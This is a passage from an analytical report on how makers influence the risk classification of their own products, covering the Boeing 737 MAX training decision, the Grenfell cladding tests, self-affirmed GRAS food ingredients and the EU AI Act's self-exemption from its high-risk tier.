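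Boeing had strong commercial reasons to want that result. It was competing with the Airbus A320neo, and simulator sessions cost airlines money and take pilots off the schedule. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, said in a hearing recorded in the committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots had to be retrained. He put the cost at $300 million for that contract alone. The contract in effect created a notch, a point in the training requirement above which Boeing would owe a large sum.

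An FAA paper raised the concern that the many small differences between the two aircraft might together call for more than Level B training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for this in its earlier projects and that the guidance didn't require considering the cumulative effect. The FAA accepted the answer in January 2016. Around the time Boeing extended MCAS, it removed the description of the software from the draft pilots' manual. In August a Boeing employee sent an email with the subject line "MAX Differences Training approved at Level B!!!!!"

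An earlier email, from June 2013, gives more direct evidence of motive. According to the House committee, it described a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function called speed trim, to avoid more demanding certification and effects on training. An employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.

Prosecutors later concentrated on the training decision. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but suspended the case under a deferred prosecution agreement in which Boeing accepted a statement of facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. According to the agreement, two of Boeing's technical pilots misled the FAA group that set the training level. By November 2016 they knew that MCAS could also operate at low speeds, but they let the group keep believing it operated only in rare high-speed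 manoeuvres. The group then left MCAS out of its final report on training, and airline manuals left it out too.

According to the agreement, other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials, who were checking the aircraft's airworthiness, about the wider role of MCAS. The deception it describes therefore concerns the training tier, not the hazard class. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots, of fraud. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing at the Justice Department's request, after the company reached a new agreement with prosecutors.

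The evidence of gaming is much stronger for the training level than for the hazard class. Boeing had a large financial interest in Level B training and admitted that its employees had withheld a fact the officials needed.

### Where the investigations differ

The Indonesian investigators spread responsibility most widely. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* lists Boeing's design, the FAA's certification, the airline's maintenance and the pilots' actions among the causes. Lion Air had installed a faulty sensor before the previous flight, and that flight's captain did not report having to cut power to the stabiliser. The investigators named nine factors, and their chairman said avoiding any one of them might have prevented the crash.

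In its 2019 report, the NTSB examined whether Boeing had good grounds for predicting how pilots would respond, and concluded that the company had not taken enough account of how several alarms at once would affect them. The NTSB said it did not analyse what the pilots had done. Its conclusion is compatible with the Indonesian findings, because a crew can make mistakes that a manufacturer should have planned for.

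The sources disagree more clearly about why the FAA knew so little. The Joint Authorities Technical Review mostly blames poor communication. Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents, and different FAA groups had seen different parts. The House committee accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". The deferred prosecution agreement falls between the two. It describes deliberate deception but says the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management did not facilitate it.

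The committee's report is partisan, but the 2013 email supports its view that Boeing had a motive for describing MCAS as it did. The evidence for a company-wide culture is less direct. The technical review's explanation of the hazard class is also still plausible, because some FAA officials knew that MCAS had changed.

### The redesign and the reforms

The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the software's power over the stabiliser among the safety issues it reviewed. The redesign dealt with all three. Boeing said MCAS would now turn on only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser too far for a pilot to overcome with the control column. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it also required simulator training.

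Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew. For critical design features, the FAA can't delegate the safety findings until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. It must also approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with those employees' work.

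In August 2024 the FAA adopted a version of the European ban on catastrophic single failures, for new designs. An advisory group had recommended in 2001 that the American rule be updated. The new rule closes a gap, but it would not necessarily have kept MCAS from being certified, because it covers only failures classed as catastrophic and Boeing had classed this failure as major. The 2020 requirement to check assumptions about pilots is more relevant, provided the FAA has enough specialists to do it. The 2019 technical review found that the agency had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment.

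The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing after the reforms. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the 2020 law found that Boeing had made its delegated staff more independent, but that managers could still use pay and layoffs to retaliate against them. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority in 2025 for three years. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a job the FAA had taken back for the MAX in 2019. Company and FAA staff issue these certificates in alternate weeks.

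## Building cladding: fire classes and the tests behind them before Grenfell

A maker of building materials has to burn a sample in a laboratory, and the result determines where builders can use the product. A test result is firmer evidence than a prediction like the one Boeing had to make about how pilots would respond to a fault. But in Britain, the makers largely chose which samples to burn and which results to show.

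On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. In its final report, the public inquiry blamed "decades of failure" by government and the construction industry, and the "systematic dishonesty" of firms that made the materials, according to Fortune's *London’s Grenfell inferno was ‘culmination of decades of failure’* (2024). The main source here for what the firms did is one volume of that report, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024). The flames spread so fast mainly because the cladding panels had cores of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. Foam insulation behind the panels made the fire worse.

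### Two sets of classes and a wall test

Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety in buildings, sorted materials by their reaction to fire, which covers how easily they ignite, spread flame and give off heat. Builders could use either British or European classes.

Class 0, the highest British class for surfaces, depended mainly on two small laboratory tests, one of how far flame spread across a sample and one of how much heat the sample added to a fire. The European classes run from A1, for materials that don't burn, through A2, B, C, D and E to F, for materials that fail even the easiest test. Laboratories decide classes B to D mainly by setting a burner against a mock corner wall and measuring the heat. A material can get Class E by resisting a small flame for a short time.

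The guidance was stricter for buildings with a storey more than 18 metres above the ground. Their outer surface had to be Class 0 or European Class B, and their insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", a standard that plastic foam can't meet.

Builders could avoid these limits by testing a complete wall under the BS 8414 standard. A laboratory builds the wall on a tall rig and lights a fire at the bottom. The wall fails if the temperature at a measuring level higher up passes 600°C too soon, and technicians stop the test if flames rise over the top. A pass covers only the exact combination of materials on the rig, so an insulation board cannot pass BS 8414 on its own.

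### What Class 0 missed

The Grenfell panels had a 3 mm polyethylene core between two 0.5 mm aluminium sheets, so three-quarters of their thickness was combustible plastic. In a surface test, the flame meets the aluminium, which can shield the core until the test ends. In a large fire, the aluminium melts or bends away and exposes the core.

An earlier polyethylene panel from the same manufacturer, Arconic, got results good enough for Class 0 in 1997. Nothing suggests Arconic rigged that test. The class was miscalibrated, because its tests measured the surface of a product whose danger was in the core. Arconic never put the later panel used on Grenfell Tower through the British tests, and the Inquiry doubted it would have passed.

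The people in government who could have dropped Class 0 received repeated warnings about cladding but were not required to act on them. Cladding fires at Knowsley Heights in 1991 and Garnock Court in 1999 led to official concern, and a committee of MPs recommended that cladding on tall buildings should either not burn or pass a full-scale test. The government made the wall test available but kept Class 0 as an alternative. In 2001 a panel with a plain polyethylene core burned violently in a large government-commissioned test. Officials neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* attributes the inaction to complacency, poor oversight of the officials responsible and, after 2010, a drive to cut regulation that took priority over safety.

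### Arconic: one panel, two shapes

Arconic sold its Reynobond 55 PE panel as a flat sheet. Fabricators then either riveted it to a frame or, as at Grenfell, folded it into a "cassette", a shallow tray that hangs on rails.

In December 2004 a French laboratory tested the panel in both its riveted and cassette forms. The riveted panel got Class B. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off too much heat. The cassette had burned ten times as quickly as the riveted panel and released seven times as much heat, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two the cladding products*. To fold a panel into a cassette, a fabricator cuts through part of the aluminium, which exposes more of the core. The cassette is also shaped like a tray, so it can hold a pool of molten plastic.

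Even the result for the riveted panel was doubtful. The test rig had a 50 mm air gap behind the panel, when 20 mm would have been more realistic. Claude Wehrle, who handled technical matters for Arconic, later wrote to colleagues that the company had got Class B by "arranging" the system to pass.

Arconic gave the riveted result to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body whose certificates many British builders relied on, but withheld the cassette result. In January 2008 the BBA issued a certificate for both forms, stating that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Cassettes failed in the same way in 2011 and 2013, and in early 2014 Arconic told its sales staff that every version with a polyethylene core was now Class E. Two months later its British sales representative sent the old certificate, without comment, to the firm installing Grenfell's cladding.

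Arconic also exploited differences between national rules. Wehrle noted in 2011 that Spain's rules ruled out the cassettes but that the company could "still work with" less restrictive countries. By 2016 Arconic had told its French sales staff to offer only a fire-resistant version, but it gave no such instruction for Britain.

Arconic argued that designers were responsible for checking that a panel suited their building, and that the certificate showed only what the panel could achieve in some configurations. Wehrle said the company had regarded the 2004 cassette result as a rogue. But Arconic's contract required it to give the BBA all its test data, and it waited more than six years to repeat the test. Wehrle declined to give oral evidence, citing French law, so the Inquiry judged his motives from a written statement and emails, including one that said the cassette's failure to reach Class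 B had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!".

### Kingspan: a pass for a product no longer on sale

Kingspan's K15 is a phenolic foam board with foil on both sides. It made up only about 5% of Grenfell's insulation, and Kingspan didn't know it was there until after the fire. K15 played a larger role by creating a market that a competitor, Celotex, then entered.

In May 2005 a wall containing Kingspan's K15 foam passed the large-scale test. The wall's outer layer was a type of non-combustible board that nobody would install on a real building. By September 2006 Kingspan had changed the foam's chemistry and perforated the foil, but it kept using the 2005 result to sell the new version.

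| Date of wall test | Insulation on the rig | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Old K15 | Passed |
| December 2007 to June 2008 (four tests) | New K15 | All failed |
| January 2014 | K15, version uncertain | Failed |
| March 2014 | Trial version | Failed |
| July 2014 | A different trial version | Passed |

A Kingspan employee described the December 2007 test as a "raging inferno", and staff ended it early for fear that the laboratory would catch fire. In July 2014 a version of K15 that Kingspan never sold passed a test, and the company used that result to market ordinary K15. The same employee had arranged for labels marked "trial" to be removed from those boards before they reached the laboratory. No wall containing the K15 then on sale had a valid classification until June 2015, about nine years after the new foam reached the market.

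Kingspan also claimed Class 0 for K15 based on tests of the foil alone, stuck to a backing that couldn't burn. It defended this as a literal reading of the guidance, which referred to the "surface" of a composite product. That was a strained but possible reading of the wording.

Kingspan's technical director said that relying on the 2005 test had been a mistake, and that other parts of the walls might have caused the later failures. The second point is fair, since the test judges a whole wall. By the same reasoning, though, the successful test on which Kingspan had built its marketing proved nothing about K15 itself. The Inquiry rejected the claim of a mistake and found that Kingspan's deception was deliberate. Kingspan withdrew the 2005 and July 2014 reports in October 2020.

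### Celotex: boards that the report left out

Celotex made most of Grenfell's insulation, a different plastic foam. It estimated that between August 2012 and January 2013 it had missed out on selling 70,000 square metres of insulation because it had no product for buildings above 18 metres. It gave Jonathan Roper, a recent business graduate, the job of filling that gap, and he worked out how Kingspan was using its single test. In November 2013 Roper warned a manager that Celotex's foam shouldn't go behind most cladding panels because "in the event of a fire it will burn".

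Celotex's first wall test, in February 2014, ended after 26 minutes when flames rose over the top of the rig. A second wall passed in May. For this one, the company used thicker outer panels and added 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which doesn't burn, at the upper measuring level and the top of the rig. It covered these boards with thinner panels to keep the surface as even as possible.

The laboratory's report did not list the extra boards, though one photograph showed them. Celotex asked the laboratory to remove the photograph, without success, and then gave customers a shortened report with no photographs. It renamed its existing foam RS5000 and advertised it as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height".

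In its defence, Celotex pointed to warnings in its brochures that the result applied only to the listed components. But the list was incomplete, so a builder who copied it exactly would have put up a wall that nobody had tested. Celotex has also said that a wall built to the published description passed a test after the fire. If so, the thicker panels may have been enough to pass, but the company didn't know that when it launched the product. That result also wouldn't have helped at Grenfell, where the foam was behind polyethylene panels. Before the tests, Roper had estimated that the foam had less than a 50% chance of passing behind metal composite panels, even with better fire barriers.

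### Certifiers who copied from each other

The BBA's customers were the manufacturers whose products it certified, and it let them suggest the wording of its certificates. It took the Class 0 claim in K15's certificate from a Kingspan brochure. When it reviewed Arconic's certificate between 2013 and 2015, it wrote to the company at least twelve times without getting the information it wanted, then closed the review using public documents.

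Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, relied on the BBA in turn. LABC gave the assessment of K15 to an inspector in Herefordshire, a county with no buildings over 18 metres, who protested that he had no experience of fire testing. He worked from the BBA certificate and Kingspan's brochure and wrote that K15 could be considered a material of limited combustibility, which was false. Kingspan then stopped its fire tests, since it could show customers the LABC certificate instead. Both certificates repeated Kingspan's claims, and only for that reason would a builder who compared them have found that they agreed.

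The Inquiry concluded that Arconic's and Kingspan's dishonesty succeeded largely because the BBA was incompetent (quoted in Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*).

The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, ran the British wall tests. Its privatisation in 1997 exposed it to "unscrupulous product manufacturers", according to ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published*. The Inquiry found that the BRE technician in charge of Celotex's second test knew about the extra boards and deliberately left them out of the report. The technician denied this. Two colleagues who checked the report didn't ask about the white layer in the photograph.

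The National House Building Council (NHBC), a large private inspection body, refused to accept Celotex's test. But in July 2016, relying on earlier desk studies, it published guidance that let builders combine common foams and panels without a full-scale wall test. No wall with the relevant metal composite panels had ever passed that test. The NHBC withdrew the guidance two weeks after the Grenfell fire.

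### Choosing the sample

A stricter pass mark would have done little to stop this. If the limit at the measuring level had been 500°C instead of 600°C, Celotex could have used thicker boards there. Arconic could still have shown only its riveted result, and Kingspan could still have tested a foam it didn't sell. When a test determines a product's risk tier, control over the sample matters as much as the pass mark.

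Makers could also repeat a test and keep the failures private. Suppose a type of wall has a 30% chance of passing on any one attempt. A maker who pays for five attempts has an 83% chance of at least one pass, and a customer who sees only the passing report will think the wall is much safer than it is.

To prevent this, someone other than the manufacturer should take the sample from stock on sale and record everything on the test rig, and the regulator should see every result. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended part of this, proposing that manufacturers give a new construction regulator the full testing history of any product they want certified.

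### The 18-metre line

Height is measured to the top floor, not the roof. If each storey is 3 metres high, the top floor of a seven-storey block is exactly 18 metres up. Taking 2 cm off each of the six storeys below would lower it to 17.88 metres, with almost no effect on how fast a fire spreads or how long people need to escape.

Developers have had more reason to build just under 18 metres since the fire, because the government has attached more duties to that threshold. The evidence that they do so is mostly anecdotal. Checking whether the cluster of blocks just below the threshold grew after each new duty took effect would be a better test than counting them, because standard storey heights produce some clustering anyway.

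Since 30 September 2026, the guidance has recommended more than one shared staircase in new blocks of flats with a storey at 18 metres or higher, according to Cedrec's *Approved Document B on fire safety upcoming changes published*. This latest duty is expensive because a second staircase takes up space on every floor that the developer could otherwise sell.

### Reforms to 2026

In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes and student housing with a storey at least 18 metres up. With a few exceptions, every material in the wall must be European Class A1 or A2. Makers can therefore no longer get plastic foam accepted on those buildings by testing it in a wall whose other materials they chose. In 2022 the government extended the ban to hotels and prohibited metal panels with plain polyethylene cores on new buildings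 of any height. The rule excludes some walls that might be safe, but an inspector can enforce it without interpreting a fire test on a whole wall.

The British classes took longer to remove. Class 0 was removed from the main body of the guidance in 2019, according to the UK government's *National Classes IA update*. Construction Management's *National classes fire testing standards permanently abolished* reports that the European classes became the guidance's only classes for reaction to fire on 2 March 2025. British tests of fire resistance, which measure how long a wall or door holds back a fire, remain until September 2029. The European test is better at exposing a dangerous core, as the results for Arconic's cassettes showed, but Arconic also got a Class B from it using a test setup with an unrealistic air gap.

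The Inquiry also recommended a single regulator for construction, because responsibility was split among several departments and agencies. The government agreed in February 2025, and as a first step it moved the Building Safety Regulator, which oversees tall residential buildings, into a new body in January 2026. But it rejected having the single regulator test and certify products itself, saying this would create a new conflict of interest. Manufacturers would therefore still pay outside laboratories and certifiers, which the regulator would supervise.

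## Food ingredients: companies that declare their own products safe

An American food company can put a new ingredient on sale without telling the FDA, which regulates most food as well as medical devices. The company only has to conclude that experts generally recognise the ingredient as safe. Cladding makers, by contrast, needed a laboratory report or a certificate to satisfy builders.

### The two tiers of 1958

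Congress created two tiers of food ingredients in 1958, when the public was worried about the growing use of chemicals in food. The upper tier is food additives, which the producer has to show the FDA are safe. The FDA then issues a regulation saying how companies may use the additive. The lower tier is substances "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, such as vinegar, vegetable oil, baking powder and many spices. These need no approval.

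The lower tier has a demanding legal test. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (1997) explains that both tiers require a reasonable certainty that the substance is not harmful as used. A GRAS substance must also pass a common knowledge test, which requires that the main evidence be publicly available, usually in a scientific journal, and that qualified experts broadly agree it shows the use is safe. An ingredient that people commonly ate before 1958 can qualify on that history alone, but a new one needs as much scientific evidence as an additive.

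An ingredient's classification therefore depends on how widely experts accept that it is safe. For example, the FDA accepted an enzyme that breaks down the lactose in milk as GRAS, but treated the material that held the enzyme in place as an additive because the safety information on that material wasn't public.

### How the exemption grew

Companies have never had to notify the FDA of a GRAS decision. In 1959 the agency published a list of GRAS substances but said it couldn't list them all. Companies could decide for themselves whether other substances were GRAS. Many still wrote to the FDA for an informal opinion, but often only the company that asked saw the reply.

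In 1969 the FDA took cyclamate sweeteners off its list after research linked them to bladder tumours in rats, and President Nixon ordered a review of the other substances. The review covered 422 of them, according to *Secret Ingredients*, but left out many that companies had declared safe themselves. From 1972 a company could petition the FDA to confirm the company's decision. The FDA had to invite public comments on each petition and publish a detailed explanation. It believed this slow process discouraged many companies from petitioning.

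In 1997 the FDA proposed a shorter notice instead, partly because it hoped more companies would tell it about their ingredients. The proposal described the change as replacing one voluntary procedure with another. The FDA began accepting notices the next year and made the system permanent in 2016.

Meanwhile, the exemption had become a common route for new ingredients. The 1958 law let new substances qualify through scientific studies, and a company that uses the exemption avoids the wait for approval. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013), thousands of chemicals have reached the market through GRAS decisions instead of additive petitions.

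When a company does send a notice, the FDA can reply that it has no questions, which is not an approval, or that the notice gives an insufficient basis for GRAS status. The company can also ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice, and may still sell the ingredient afterwards. Of the 1,215 notices the FDA had finished with by March 2025, it had no questions about 961 (79%) and found 23 (2%) insufficient. Companies had withdrawn the other 231 (19%).

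### Who makes the decision

In a 2013 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Neltner and colleagues examined who made the safety decisions behind 451 notices to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. Pew, where three of the researchers worked, reports that an employee of the manufacturer made 22% of the decisions and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made 13%. Expert panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultants made the other 64%, so nobody independent of the manufacturer made any of the decisions.

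At least one of the same ten experts served on 225 of the 290 panels, or 78%.

The choice of experts matters because the panel is supposed to represent scientific opinion. Suppose 30% of qualified experts doubt that an ingredient is safe, which may be too much disagreement for it to be generally recognized as safe. Three experts chosen at random would all approve it about 34% of the time. Three experts chosen because they usually approve such ingredients would all approve it nearly every time, even if each gave an honest opinion.

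In NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* (2013), a defender of the panels replied that critics should be pleased to see an eminent toxicologist on so many of them. This is a reasonable point about competence, and a conflict of interest doesn't prove a decision was wrong. But companies choose their own panels, so an expert who often says no can expect less work.

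In 2017, the FDA published draft advice that companies choosing panels should disclose financial conflicts, form a new panel for each case and keep the organisers off it. Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023), in *Out of balance*, checked 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found no sign that any panel had followed the advice. Seven people held 46% of the 732 panel seats, and a managing partner at one consulting firm regularly sat on panels that the firm had organised. Manufacturers' own employees made 30% of the decisions, up from 22% in the 2013 study. Two of the three researchers had also worked on that study, and they want notices to be compulsory, but anyone can check their data in public files.

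Both studies cover only decisions that companies chose to show the FDA. Nobody has comparable figures for the rest.

### Tara flour

On 17 June 2022 Daily Harvest recalled its French Lentil + Leek Crumbles, a frozen plant-based product, after customers complained of stomach illness and signs of liver trouble such as jaundice. The FDA's *Investigation of Adverse Event Reports* (2022) counted 393 people reported ill, of whom 133 went to hospital and none died. These cases were not confirmed. The count may include unrelated illnesses that people reported because of the heavy publicity, and it may miss people who fell ill but didn't report it.

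Daily Harvest blamed tara flour, a protein source made from the seeds of a South American tree. In a letter quoted by LA Weekly, the company said it had used the flour only in this product, and that tests had ruled out pesticides and heavy metals as the cause. It also said other companies in North America had used the flour before.

The FDA was less sure about tara flour. It confirmed that the crumbles were the source of the illnesses but couldn't determine the specific cause, and it had not traced where the flour came from. The title of Food Safety News' *FDA says tara flour was likely behind illnesses tied to Daily Harvest* (2023) goes further than the FDA report that the article quotes. *Recent Use of Novel Data Streams During Foodborne Illness Cluster Investigations* notes that chemical and microbiological tests on samples from homes and warehouses produced no significant findings.

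The illnesses prompted the FDA to assess the flour's legal status. In May 2024, nearly two years after the recall, the FDA (2024) announced that tara flour was not GRAS, because there was too little data on its use in food and no history of safe use. That made it an unapproved additive, which companies may not sell in food. The FDA also said it had found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak. National Law Review's *FDA Concludes Tara Flour Not GRAS* (2024) warns against confusing the flour with tara gum, a thickener from another part of the same seed that the FDA considers safe.

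The evidence against the flour is circumstantial. Daily Harvest's account would explain why only the crumbles made people ill, but so would contamination of another ingredient or a manufacturing fault. The company also had an interest in blaming a supplier's ingredient.

It is much better established that tara flour was put in too low a tier. A new ingredient needs published evidence and expert agreement to be in the lower tier, and tara flour had neither, whether or not it made anyone ill. The FDA didn't say in its announcement that anyone hid data, so this may have been carelessness rather than gaming.

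### Counting what nobody reports

By the usual estimate, companies were using about 1,000 substances in January 2011 based on GRAS decisions they had never reported to the FDA. Pew Charitable Trusts (2013) repeats this figure from a 2011 study by Neltner and others, who interviewed people in the food industry and reviewed public notices and reports. The estimate covers substances in human food and in packaging that touches it, but excludes ingredients in common use before 1958 and flavourings that an industry association had assessed.

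The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis from August 2026, takes 1,000 as the minimum and 3,000 as the maximum for human and animal food together, and uses the midpoint, 2,000, as its main estimate. The maximum is an assumption, and the agency asked the public for better information. The analysis separately counts another 1,740 flavourings that FDA regulations do not authorise. Their names are known because the industry association's own panel has judged them to be GRAS.

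To estimate how many companies made unreported decisions, the FDA assumed that they resembled the companies that sent notices. It had received 1,309 notices from 673 companies, so 2,000 unreported substances would mean

2,000 × 673/1,309 = about 1,028 companies.

The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how many unreported decisions might be wrong. If the FDA would find about 2% of them insufficient, as it did with the notices, 1,000 to 3,000 substances would include 19 to 57 bad decisions. If every withdrawn notice also hid a bad decision, the rate would be about 21%, or 209 to 627 bad decisions. Even this wide range may be wrong. A company with weak evidence has a good reason not to send a notice, which would make the unreported decisions worse than the reported ones. But companies may also skip the notice for ingredients so ordinary that it seems pointless.

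The FDA can't calculate an error rate for companies' GRAS decisions because it doesn't know how many they made or how many were wrong. The recall studies of medical devices started from a list of cleared devices, and German researchers could compare banks' estimates with recorded defaults. Nobody has a list of unreported GRAS decisions, so the FDA can't draw a random sample of them. Food labels can show that a company uses an ingredient, but not the evidence behind its decision. The FDA therefore learns of some errors only when people fall ill, and these are likely to be the errors that cause sudden, obvious harm.

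The lack of reporting is a bigger problem here than self-classification. A law can let companies choose their own tier and still make them report the choice. The EU's AI Act, as originally adopted, required this of companies that exempted their own systems from its high-risk tier.

### Same standard, with or without notice

Defenders of the system point out that a company must meet the same legal standard whether or not it notifies the FDA. If the FDA challenges an ingredient, the company has to prove that the ingredient is GRAS, and the agency can stop sales if it isn't. The company also remains responsible for any harm. In 2021 a federal court in New York upheld the 2016 rule, which leaves notice voluntary, against a challenge by consumer and environmental groups.

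The exemption also spares the FDA from having to approve ordinary cooking ingredients, which leaves it more time for unfamiliar ones. And many companies do send notices. On the FDA's assumptions, they have done so for between 30% and 57% of the substances they have judged to be GRAS.

But companies may not meet the same standard equally often, and the FDA can't check a decision it doesn't know about. Liability works best when harm is quick and easy to trace. Daily Harvest's customers fell ill soon enough to connect their symptoms with one product, but the FDA still couldn't find the cause. If an ingredient raised the lifetime risk of a liver disease from 1% to 1.1% among 10 million people, it would cause 10,000 cases on top of the 100,000 that would have happened anyway, and no doctor could tell which were which. Companies are unlikely to have to pay for this kind of harm, so the threat of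 a lawsuit gives them little reason to look for it.

### The proposal to require notices

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA to explore a rule that would "eliminate the self-affirmed GRAS pathway", as Mondaq's *Trump Administration's First Unified Agenda Lists FDA Proposal to Overhaul GRAS Regulations* reports. The proposal the FDA published on 11 August 2026 would make companies send it notices but would still let them decide whether their ingredients are safe. A company could go on selling an ingredient before it sent the notice and while the FDA reviewed it (Holland & Knight, 2026).

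Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) describes a shorter form for ingredients already on sale when the rule takes effect. For a limited time, companies could use it to report a substance and its uses without the underlying safety data. An ingredient like tara flour, if already on sale, could therefore get onto the FDA's list without anyone at the agency seeing that the evidence was missing. But the FDA would at least know the ingredient existed and could ask questions.

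The FDA estimates the cost at about $10.5 million a year, with a range of $4.1 million to $24.6 million. It couldn't quantify the benefits and asked for information on the illnesses and deaths that wrongly classified ingredients cause.

Consumer groups think the proposal is too weak. CSPI (2026) calls it an important step, but objects that the FDA still wouldn't have the full picture of chemicals already in food. The group supports a New York bill that would make companies disclose their safety evidence, which was awaiting the governor's signature in August. Writing for Consumer Reports, Ronholm (2026) argues in *A Regulatory Mirage* that a missing notice should trigger immediate action, whereas the proposal would only make it a factor in later reviews. Ronholm also cites media reports that FDA staff doubt they have the resources for the extra work. According to Kelley Drye's *FDA’s Proposed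 GRAS Rule*, the FDA expects that the shorter forms alone could bring 155 submissions in a year. Matouskova and colleagues counted 77 notices for 2020, though a full notice takes longer to review than a shorter form.

The proposal may also fail in court. The FDA used to say that it had no authority to require notices, according to Morrison Foerster's *Proposed Food Additive Reporting Would Upend Decades of Voluntary Disclosure* (2026). The 2021 ruling is of limited help because it allowed the FDA to keep notices voluntary, not to make them compulsory. Food Processing's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* adds that, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A Senate bill, the Better Food Disclosure Act, would remove the doubt by writing the requirement into the statute.

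Sherman (2026), in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, reports that in October FDA officials were still asking for comments and explaining that the rule would keep the exemption from approval. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026) sets 9 December 2026 as the deadline for comments. At the start of December, companies could still sell a new ingredient without telling the agency. Food Processing, which had expected the proposal in December rather than August, thought a binding rule unlikely before late 2028 or 2029.

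## AI uses sorted by law: who decides what is high-risk

Like American food companies, developers of AI systems in the European Union can put some of their own products in a lighter tier. But the EU's AI Act requires them to write down their reasons and enter the product in a register. These rules don't take effect until December 2027, so the evidence so far on how they will work comes from the law, the European Commission's draft guidance, a trial at one large company, and similar schemes in North America.

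### The tiers of the AI Act

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The same text-matching software can be in the bottom tier when it sorts recipes and in the high-risk tier when it sorts job applicants.

The top tier consists of banned practices, such as social scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, added two more from 2 December 2026: making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and making child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks this ban if it sells a system for either purpose. Even if its sales material mentions neither purpose, it breaks the ban if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards.

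An AI system can be high-risk by two routes. The product route covers AI that is a product regulated by other EU safety laws, such as a lift, toy or medical device, or a safety component of one. The AI is high-risk if an outside body must check that the product meets those laws. The listed-use route covers particular uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The list includes software for selecting job applicants, for example, but not software for promoting a company as a good place to work.

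The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, has to manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it. For most listed uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance, and only biometric systems may need an outside body to do so. The step up to high-risk is therefore much smaller than the step from FDA clearance to premarket approval.

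The Act also sets transparency duties below these tiers. Providers must, for instance, make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text. A system can be subject to both these duties and the high-risk ones. The Act sets few duties for most other AI systems.

### Four conditions and an exception

Article 6(3) lets the provider take a system with a listed use out of the high-risk tier if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples in this table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

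| Condition | What the system may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sort school applications by the grade applied for, or flag exact duplicates | Score documents or label them "useful" and "less useful" |
| (b) Improving finished human work | Point out contradictions in a completed decision | Propose a substantially different result |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Show that a teacher's marks depart from their usual pattern | Replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review |
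| (d) Preparatory task | Find the legal provisions a benefits officer needs | Recommend a decision on the individual case |

A system that meets one of these conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting how well people would do a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height may not be. In the Commission's example, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions could qualify under condition (c), but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

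The conditions for exemption describe the kind of task a system does, not how dangerous it is. On the Commission's reading, a provider whose system meets one of them doesn't have to assess separately whether it could cause significant harm, and some risk may remain. This makes the exemption simpler to apply, but it could be miscalibrated where a narrow task can do serious damage. A program that wrongly discards university applications as duplicates could deprive applicants of a place without evaluating anyone. To address this, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly, so that an exempt system never materially influences a decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

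The draft also rules out two easy ways of getting a lower tier. A provider can't make a system exempt just by requiring a human to approve its output, because the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider also can't get an exemption by splitting a ranking system into a CV reader, a scorer and a display that each look harmless. If the parts together materially influence decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one system.

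### What goes on record

A provider that claims the exemption has to write an assessment before it puts the system on the market. According to the European Commission, the provider should describe the system's purpose and explain why it falls under a listed use, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The authorities can ask for the assessment at any time.

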